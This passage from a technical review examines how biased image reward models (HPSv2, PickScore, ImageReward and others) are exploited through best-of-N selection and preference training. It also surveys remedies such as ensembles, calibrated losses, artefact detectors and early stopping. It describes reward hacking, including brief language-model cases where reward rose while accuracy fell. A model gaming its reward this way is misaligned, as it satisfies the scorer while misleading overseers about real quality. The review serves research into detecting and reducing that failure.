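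| Pick-a-Pic, used for PickScore | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

They conclude that these differences are a natural explanation for the opposite preferences. The data can explain HPSv2's preference, because a scorer trained on HPDv2 can learn that vivid, detailed images tend to win. But the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are neither more nor less vivid than the rejected ones, so a scorer trained on it should ignore vividness rather than penalise it.

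Users could dislike vivid colour even if the preferred and rejected images in Pick-a-Pic are equally vivid on average. Suppose the better images also tend to be more vivid, perhaps because newer generators improve both quality and vividness. The preferred images should then be more vivid on average, unless users disliked vividness itself enough to cancel the effect. In that case, a scorer that learned to recognise quality separately from vividness would give vivid colour a negative weight.

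Users may also prefer moderate colour to both dull and garish alternatives, which would again leave no average colour gap between chosen and rejected images. Training on PickScore's pairs would then make a vivid generator's images more muted and a plain generator's images more colourful. This fits the HPSv2 scores, which fell for BrushNet but rose slightly for FLUX.1 Fill, although the rise could equally come from better pictures in general.

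HPDv2's gap is ambiguous too. Its images come from several generators, and annotators may have preferred the output of better generators whose images were also more vivid. HPSv2 could then have learned to use vividness as a proxy for generator quality, even if the annotators didn't care about it. A more direct test would change only the brightness or saturation of an image and score each version.

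### The same bias on a plain and a vivid generator

Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2's pairs made BrushNet's already vivid results too bright, too intricate and unnaturally colourful, but made FLUX.1 Fill's plainer results more pleasing.

A small model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that people like a certain vividness v\* best, and that their liking falls with the square of the distance from it. Training raises vividness by t from a starting value v₀, and improves other qualities at a steady rate g along the way. The overall quality, apart from a constant, is

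g·t − (v₀ + t − v\*)²

and it peaks at

t = v\* − v₀ + g/2

If the ideal vividness is 6 and g is 1, a plain generator that starts at 3 improves until its vividness has risen by 3.5, while a vivid generator that starts at 6, with the same scorer and bias, improves only until it has risen by 0.5. Where gains stop therefore depends on both the scorer and the generator, so an N or training length that is safe for one generator may be too much for another.

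The model also implies that the plain generator will eventually overshoot, which fits the late decline in GPT-4's scores for both generators. It predicts a later decline for FLUX.1 Fill, but the training settings differed too much to test this by comparing the curves.

### Tastes that many scorers share

HPSv2's preference for colour is common among reward models. The ensemble weights its nine reward models equally, but on BrushNet its ratings are about three quarters of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's, or slightly further. This suggests that most of the nine have preferences closer to HPSv2's than to PickScore's, although the ensemble's higher learning rate may also contribute to the result.

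*Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPSv2 and ImageReward strongly favour images made with a large guidance scale, which tend to be highly saturated. If a developer varies the guidance scale among the candidates, these scorers will therefore tend to pick images made at the higher scales. The bias also distorts evaluation, because a new sampling method can score higher just by having the same effect as a larger guidance scale. The paper controls for this by estimating each method's effective guidance scale and comparing the method with ordinary guidance at that scale.

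Newer scorers have similar problems. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes tuning the sampler's settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux to raise HPSv3's score. For most settings, the win rate judged by HPSv3 went up while the win rate judged by Gemini went down. In one example, with a prompt for a black-and-white image, HPSv3 scores a colour image higher than a correct black-and-white one.

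Some image reward models tend to give higher scores to attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used a generative model to alter one attribute at a time in photographs of faces. Seven models then scored the results, with the caption "a photo of a face" where they needed one. Attractiveness correlated with the scores of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, while ImageReward was less affected. Several of these models started from CLIP, which served as a control, so the bias probably came from training on human preferences. Because some edits may have produced cleaner images than others, the study also tested real photographs.

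*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimises images for reward more strongly than selection does. It uses ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise to raise a reward model's score without changing the generator's weights. With HPS and ImageReward, pictures of diverse people converged towards White subjects. PickScore produced the largest increase in exposed skin and in images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work.

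These preferences can match what people choose. If most annotators prefer an attractive face, a scorer that gives it a higher score is consistent with its training data. But selecting images by score can still turn a mild average preference into a consistent one.

### Training on one reward at a time

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro with different rewards and tracked how its images scored on other measures. The rewards were HPS, Grounding DINO (an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt), ORM (a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. They used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, so their results show how each reward shifts the model's output, but not the effect of N.

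Each reward used alone mainly improved scores in its own family. With HPS, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the two measures of prompt match fell. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the opposite happened. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. HPS produced saturated colours and striking backgrounds, while Grounding DINO and ORM produced plain scenes centred on a few objects. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained too strong.

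Lower scores from other reward models don't necessarily mean worse pictures. Hong and colleagues also tested the tuned versions of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

| Reward in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
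|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The small generator started with low ratings, and every reward improved all three. On the large one, HPS raised aesthetics by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07 and consistency by 0.02. This resembles the contrast between FLUX.1 Fill and BrushNet, because the same reward helped the weaker generator and did some harm to the stronger one. But ORM improved all three ratings at both sizes, so a narrow reward doesn't always lower the ratings it leaves out.

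### Artefacts that most scores overlook

Structural artefacts appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the scorers could recognise such faults. Each pair has one image with an artefact and one without, for the same prompt. The test also includes MANIQA and DeQA, two models built to rate image quality. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

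| Scorer | Clean image scores higher | Tie | Flawed image scores higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Reward models with similar accuracy can have different faults. Grounding DINO, ORM and UnifiedReward often gave both images the same score, but when their scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 74% to 78% of cases. HPS never gave both images the same score, but it scored the clean image higher in only 53% of cases, which is no better than guessing on a test of this size. The Aesthetic score and MANIQA did significantly worse than guessing, so selecting images with them would probably make artefacts more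 common.

The test accuracies allow a rough estimate of the effect on best-of-N. If 20% of candidates have an artefact, and the scores of clean and flawed images follow normal distributions with the same spread, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would have an artefact about 7% of the time with ImageReward, 17% with HPS and 29% with the Aesthetic score. The estimate also assumes that the 202 pairs resemble ordinary candidates, but Hong and colleagues chose them to show clear examples.

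None of the rewards made artefacts meaningfully rarer during training, as measured by ArtifactReward, a detector Hong and colleagues built as a remedy. There is stronger evidence that these rewards fail to remove artefacts than that they create them. The small generator's realism rating even rose under every reward.

### Selection without training

In a training experiment, the scorer's errors are hard to separate from the effects of the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. Best-of-N selection without training leaves the generator unchanged, so any change in the chosen images comes from the scorer and the number of candidates.

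Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, used selection for this purpose with an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. They picked the best of 16, 64 and 256 images with several scorers. In their examples, the images chosen by BLIP-2, a general image-and-text model, got worse as the number of candidates grew. Some of ImageReward's choices showed objects only partly in view, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic at larger N. Because these examples are hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

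Their human labels give firmer evidence about counting. Annotators judged whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. On prompts such as "a realistic photo of three dogs", PickScore ranked a matching image above a non-matching one 73% of the time, compared with 66% for ImageReward and 57% for BLIP-2. Averaged over the object types, PickScore and ImageReward both reached 81% on prompts for one object, but only 59% and 51% on prompts for six. Given a prompt for six dogs, the image ImageReward scored highest in a large pool would therefore be hardly more likely to show six dogs than one picked at random.

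In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of ImageNet classes, such as breeds of dog, and kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently. As the number of candidates grew, the selected images became easier to recognise but less varied. The classifier scores one image at a time, so it cannot penalise images for being nearly identical to each other. The researchers call this kind of overfitting to a scorer's bias "verifier hacking".

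They then used FLUX.1-dev to generate 96 images for each of the 200 varied prompts in DrawBench and kept the best one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an outside judge, rated the results out of 100.

| Images chosen by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
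| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank under all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images with either the Aesthetic scorer or CLIPScore lowered the other score by about 2%, but Gemini's rating rose whichever scorer was used. Ma and colleagues explain that selection leaves the generator unchanged, so the selected images are still ones it would normally produce. Fine-tuning on the same scores can make the generator produce only one type of high-scoring image. Their result supports the view that training, rather than selection alone, causes the worst damage.

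*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared more scorers on Infinity-2B, an autoregressive generator. The table shows results on T2I-CompBench++ for the best of 195 images.

| Images chosen by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
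| Aesthetic | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Selecting images with ImageReward worked well for colour, shape and texture but hardly improved spatial relations. Selecting with LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that others had fine-tuned to judge how well images match prompts, raised the spatial score by 0.10. The generator must therefore have produced images with better layouts that ImageReward failed to select. For the prompt "a moon over a cow", many pools might contain a correct image that never became the preferred one. A training experiment can't easily show this, because a generator tuned on poor choices looks much like one that can't do the task.

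The spatial weakness varies with the generator. When Ma and colleagues used ImageReward to select the best of 64 images from FLUX.1-dev, the spatial score rose from 0.24 to 0.32. ImageReward's lead on colour, shape and texture should be treated with some caution, because the benchmark measures these with a BLIP model and ImageReward was itself built on BLIP.

Riise and colleagues also varied the number of images on DrawBench. These are the results when the Aesthetic score made the choice:

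| Images per prompt | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Most of the loss in prompt match had occurred by 54 images, and the loss grew only slightly after that. A steady bias should produce this pattern under the normal model, because the best score rises only from about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean at N = 54 to about 3.0 at N = 390. There is no sign here of a sudden failure at the top of the score range.

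Scores can also stop distinguishing between good candidates. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), the ImageReward score of the selected images rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of a 300-second search. The paper attributes this to reward over-optimisation, but a flat score looks more like a ceiling. Riise and colleagues, however, found that the best ImageReward score kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, up to 500. The difference may come from the generators or the prompts.

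### Which errors a second scorer can reveal

The errors differ in how much a developer can learn about them by comparing scores:

| Error | How widely reward models share it | What a second reward model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Too vivid or too muted | HPSv2 and PickScore pull in different directions | Its score falls while the training score rises |
| Poor spatial layout | ImageReward is weaker here than LLaVA-OneVision | A suitable vision-language model can find better candidates |
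| High saturation or attractive faces | Several preference-trained models share the taste | Both scores may rise together |
| Structural artefacts | Most scorers tested detect them poorly | Scores may tie or disagree at random |
| Wrong number of objects | PickScore and ImageReward are both weak at high counts | Agreement between them says little about the count |
| Too little variety | Affects any model that scores one image at a time | Nothing, unless the developer compares whole sets of images |

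## Reducing the damage from biased reward models

A developer who suspects that a reward model is biased can combine it with others, use a loss that sets a finite target, add a scorer for a fault the others miss, or optimise less. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on image pairs. The rest of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on image generators or from language models.

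### Averaging ranks across scorers

Shen and colleagues' ensemble changes only which two candidates form a pair. It ranks a prompt's candidates under each reward model, with 1 for the highest score, and averages each candidate's ranks. The candidate with the lowest average becomes the preferred image and the one with the highest becomes the dispreferred image. Because the method uses only ranks, the developer doesn't have to decide how many points of ImageReward equal one point of HPSv2. The method assumes that the reward models make different mistakes.

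Suppose a pool holds four pictures for the prompt "The moon is over the cow". A is correct and has natural colours, and people would choose it. B is garish, C is dull, and D looks like A but also contains a farmer, whom the prompt doesn't mention. Three scorers rate the pictures. One gives higher scores for vivid colour, another gives higher scores for muted colour, and the third ignores colour, but all three give higher scores to pictures with people in them.

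| Picture | Rank, vivid scorer | Rank, muted scorer | Rank, indifferent scorer | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: natural colours | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| B: garish | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |
| C: dull | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 |
| D: natural colours, added farmer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Averaging cancels the scorers' opposite colour biases. Without D, B would score highest with the first scorer and C with the second, but A would have the best average. Both scorers are biased towards pictures with people, so that bias remains after averaging. The ensemble therefore pairs D with C, and a generator trained on many such pairs learns to add farmers. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a real example of this bias, in which a reward model tended to score pictures with people higher and a generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for.

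An ensemble helps less when its members share more of their error. Suppose nine scorers each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and their scores are averaged on a common scale. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.87 with quality. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all nine, the correlation is only 0.61, and adding more such scorers could not raise it above 0.63.

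Averaging also makes the shared error more consistent across pairs. In the second case, the correlation with the shared error rises from 0.61 for a single scorer to 0.75 for the average of nine, because averaging reduces the individual noise that partly hid the shared error.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found both the benefit and the limit of reward model ensembles in language models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles of five did better than single reward models, and did best when each member came from a different pretraining run.

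The ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake. Models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock answer formats. Four of Shen and colleagues' nine image scorers build on CLIP, so they probably protect against errors less well than four unrelated scorers would.

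*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result. If the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, tuning on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of tuning on the true reward, but shared errors remain. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but eventually accuracy on school maths problems fell while the combined reward kept rising.

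### Signs that the image ensemble is hacked

The ensemble gave the best results in Shen and colleagues' scaling experiments, but in their 2026 extension they conclude that it still suffers from reward hacking. They base this on a comparison with CaPO's training method. On FLUX.1 Fill, the plain ensemble scored higher than CaPO under eight of the nine reward models but 0.9 points lower under GPT-4. On BrushNet, it scored higher under five of the nine but 0.6 points lower under GPT-4.

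This is weaker evidence than the late decline with HPSv2's pairs. GPT-4 rated both methods well above the untrained generators, and the BrushNet difference is smaller than the 0.9-point spread that Shen and colleagues report for that model's GPT-4 score.

They tried several changes to the ensemble. GPT-4 gave these scores on BrushBench:

| Version | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
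| Plain ensemble | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Weighted by GPT-4 results | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Weighted by GPT-4 results, with softmax | 83.1 | 88.1 |
| CaPO | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| Calibrated ensemble (CaEN) | 83.7 | 88.5 |

(For BrushNet, the scores without VQAScore and with CaPO are both 83.659, so one of them may be a copying error.)

FLUX.1 Fill scored highest with the version whose weights came from GPT-4's ratings in the 16-candidate comparison, so GPT-4 both set the weights and graded the result. The decision to drop VQAScore has a milder form of the same problem, because it was based partly on VQAScore's low ratings from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues caution that simple weighting may make reward hacking worse.

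The weights also cast doubt on the smaller differences in the table. If they are the raw GPT-4 scores on BrushBench, the largest weight for FLUX.1 Fill (84.7, for HPSv2) is only 1% above the smallest (83.9, for VQAScore). Such weights would do little more than break ties, so the weighted ensemble would choose almost the same pairs as the plain one. A gain of 1.6 points from nearly identical pairs would suggest that separate training runs can differ by that much by chance. That would make the ranking of the variants unreliable, though not the improvement over the untrained generators.

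### Calibrating the scores

Adding raw scores gives the most influence to whichever reward model has the widest range. In CaPO, Lee and colleagues replace each score with an average win rate. For candidate x_i and reward model R, the calibrated reward is

R_ca(x_i) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ σ(R(x_i) − R(x_j)), summed over the other candidates j

Each term is the probability that x_i would beat x_j, if differences in score translate into preferences as they do for PickScore. CaEN, Shen and colleagues' calibrated ensemble, replaces the sigmoid with a win count, which is 1 if x_i scores higher than x_j and 0 if it scores lower. Both methods then average the results over the reward models.

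The table shows the gap between the best and worst of four candidates when the same scores are shifted, stretched or compressed.

| Scores | Raw gap | CaPO's gap | Win-count gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 103, 102, 101, 100 | 3 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 30, 20, 10, 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 |

Comparing candidates with one another removes any constant offset. The sigmoid also stops a scorer with a wide range from dominating, but a scorer with a narrow range still has little influence. The win count removes this imbalance because it depends only on the order of the scores.

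CaEN's win count has the drawback of ignoring how much scores differ. If a scorer gives four pictures almost equal scores, CaPO produces a gap close to zero, while CaEN still counts any difference, however small, as a full win. Counting wins this way suits a scorer whose small differences are meaningful, but it amplifies noise from one like VQAScore, which often gives many candidates scores close to its maximum.

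Without ties, the win count is simply the rank in another form, (N − rank)/(N − 1). With equal weights, CaEN therefore ranks the candidates exactly as the plain ensemble does and picks the same best and worst. The main change is in the loss. Let Δ stand for the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, which grows as the generator comes to favour the preferred image. CaPO and CaEN both minimise

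loss = (target − Δ)²

where the target is the difference in average calibrated reward between the two images. In the example with the farmer, D has an average rank of 1 and C an average rank of 3.33, so CaEN's target is (3.33 − 1)/3 = 0.78. DPO always rewards a larger Δ, but this loss is lowest at 0.78 and rises again if Δ overshoots. IPO also sets a finite target, but it uses 1 for every pair, including pairs that the scorers can barely tell apart.

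A finite target doesn't guarantee that the model moves less, because the distance also depends on β. For FLUX.1 Fill, Shen and colleagues tried β values of 30, 50 and 100 with the new loss, compared with 2,000 for the plain ensemble with DPO. At β = 50, the two changes in denoising error must differ by about 0.016 to reach a target of 0.78. If both losses measure errors on the same scale, ordinary DPO at β = 2000 would have almost no further effect once that difference reached 0.003.

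Lee and colleagues tested the loss on image pairs in the same experiment where DPO on VILA's pairs lowered SDXL's prompt match. The table gives each tuned model's win rate against the original.

| Loss | By VILA | By VQAScore | By MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 46.4% | 52.6% |
| IPO | 76.1% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| CaPO | 83.1% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

CaPO raised the training score most and almost avoided the drop in prompt match. In another test, with pairs chosen by PickScore, DPO left SDXL's average VQAScore nearly unchanged (0.825, from 0.826), while CaPO raised it to 0.838. Both results suggest that the loss function can reduce side effects. But all the evaluations were automatic, and calibration may not explain all of CaPO's gain, because CaPO also gives different noise levels different weights in training. In an experiment with three reward models, weighting the noise levels equally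 cut its win rate on VILA from 79.2% to 70.8%.

CaEN's advantage over CaPO is less certain. GPT-4's scores for the two differ by less than 0.1 points on each generator. Shen and colleagues prefer CaEN partly because it scores higher under most of the reward models, but when the plain ensemble beat CaPO in the same way, they treated it as a sign of hacking.

They also found that CaEN amplified the biases its members share. To offset this, they gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, two general-purpose scorers that had not consistently raised their own scores in the earlier test. Those scorers may favour different images from the rest, but relying on them makes the labels noisier.

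### Adding a scorer for a known blind spot

Averaging and calibration cannot reveal a fault that none of the scorers detects, such as a sixth finger. The developer needs a new scorer that detects it. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward for structural faults of this kind, using about 200 generated images, some with artefacts and some without.

Their method does not change the weights of the underlying vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and improves only the question put to it. The starting question is whether the image has unrealistic-looking artefacts. An automated procedure collects images the model misjudges, analyses the errors, rewrites the question and keeps the versions that best separate clean images from flawed ones. One optimised version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The reward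 is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

ArtifactReward reached 80% on the 202-pair artefact test, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. If the tuning images came from the same pairs, the 80% is somewhat optimistic. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards when training Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark before and after the addition.

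| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

The addition improved realism every time, and on the larger generator it more than made up for the realism lost with HPS alone. Aesthetics scores fell in every run that used HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of the lost score had come from the bias toward exaggerated colour.

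*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models trained only on GenEval's object checks produced simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding a human-preference reward such as HPS brought back richer scenes while keeping the required objects.

Neither experiment used preference pairs, but a developer could use ArtifactReward to screen candidates before ranking them, and the artefact test suggests that this would help. If 20% of candidates have an artefact, the normal model used earlier for ImageReward and HPS implies that the image with the highest ArtifactReward score among 16 would be flawed about 2% of the time, compared with 7% for ImageReward. The method requires somebody to notice the fault first and collect examples of it. A generator heavily optimised against ArtifactReward may also learn to produce artefacts that the reward model misses.

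### An earlier approach: confidence from contrasting prompts

In 2024, Kim and colleagues proposed TextNorm, which asks how much better an image fits its own prompt than similar but wrong ones. For "The moon is over the cow", the contrasting prompts might include "The cow is over the moon" and "The moon is over two cows". If r_0 is the image's score for the real prompt and r_j its score for contrasting prompt j, the new score is

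exp(r_0/τ) / [exp(r_0/τ) + Σ exp(r_j/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the scores are compared. A scorer that can't tell the prompts apart produces a low value, even if r_0 is high.

The formula also removes some biases exactly. If a reward model adds a fixed bonus for vivid colour whatever the prompt, the bonus multiplies every term by the same factor and cancels. Any reward for beauty that doesn't depend on the prompt also cancels, so TextNorm measures how well an image matches its prompt rather than its overall quality.

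In one test, PickScore alone scored a matching image above a non-matching one 76% of the time. TextNorm with prompts from a language model raised this to 78%, and combining PickScore with ImageReward, with a penalty when the two disagreed, raised it to 82%. Using random prompts lowered it to 64%, so TextNorm depends on contrasting prompts that describe plausible errors.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the ten highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt. When people judged which image matched the prompt better, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, prompt match improved more but image quality fell, which is consistent with TextNorm removing credit for beauty. They did not test TextNorm on best-versus-worst pairs.

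### Limiting the optimisation

A developer can also keep the biased scorer and use less optimisation.

| Limit | Evidence from image pairs |
|---|---|
| Larger β | HPSv2's pairs led to a late decline on FLUX.1 Fill even at β = 8000 |
| Early stopping on an independent judge | The HPSv2 curves support it in hindsight, but nobody tested a rule set in advance |
| Cap on N | With HPS, DPO on Janus-Pro did better at 8 candidates than at 16 |
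| New images from the updated generator | Janus-Pro gained a little in-domain from extra rounds, with the same scorer throughout |
| New human labels and a retrained scorer | No direct test |

A larger β penalises every departure from the reference model, good or bad. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence multiplies the probability of each image by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its score. A score that is one point too high therefore inflates an image's relative probability by exp(1/β), or 2.7 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 0.5. But an image that deserves one more point gains by exactly the same factor, so raising β shrinks the benefit along with the damage. (These values of β apply to rewards measured in points, not to the denoising errors in the image loss.)

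Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the shortfall from using an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. In reinforcement learning on diffusion models, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that a KL penalty mainly delayed hacking. Runs with and without the penalty looked similarly hacked once they reached similar rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise regard the penalty as a complement to better reward models, not a replacement for them. With DPO, a larger β doesn't reliably keep the generator closer to the reference.

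Early stopping needs a score that falls when image quality does. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the training reward and a held-out PickScore rose together at first. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the training reward fluctuated or levelled off. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, HPSv2's own score did not signal the drop in quality.

Kim and colleagues used the training reward itself to choose a checkpoint, taking the earliest one at which the most images outscored the original model's. This avoids training beyond the point where scores show a benefit, but it misses any decline in image quality that raises the scores.

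A safer rule is to generate images from a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular intervals and compare them with images from the best earlier checkpoint, using a judge that didn't choose the preference pairs. Training stops after several consecutive losses, since a single loss may be noise. The judge's score for the chosen checkpoint will be slightly too high because the developer picked the checkpoint for that score, so the final evaluation needs a different judge or people.

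Stopping training after a fixed number of steps is an unreliable way to limit reward hacking. *DiT-Reward* (2026) found that hacking emerged at a similar stage of reinforcement learning with two different reward models, and used step 1,020 as the common reference point. Faces and objects became frontal and rigid, and invented details accumulated. The timing was probably similar largely because the training setup was shared, and a different learning rate could change it.

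Researchers have also looked for warning signs that need no judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys several, including outliers in a reward model's internal representations and estimates of its uncertainty. Disagreement between reward models may be another, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that it grew during reinforcement learning. These signs have been studied mainly in language models, and disagreement can't reveal an error that all the reward models share.

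Capping N makes the pairs favour a bias less consistently, but it also narrows the quality gap. In the earlier brightness example, going from 16 candidates to 4 would cut the brightness and quality gaps by about 42% each, so the pairs would contain more labelling errors and be just as biased relative to their quality. A cap makes most sense when an independent judge's scores have already fallen at larger N for the same generator and scorer.

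Lee and colleagues left training CaPO on fresh images to future work, but fresh images alone would not correct the old reward model's errors. Retraining the reward model on the new images addresses those errors directly, although Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey that a model and an evaluator that adapt only to each other can come to rely on the same shortcuts. People therefore have to label at least some of the new images. ArtifactReward suggests that a few hundred labelled images may be enough to target one newly discovered fault.
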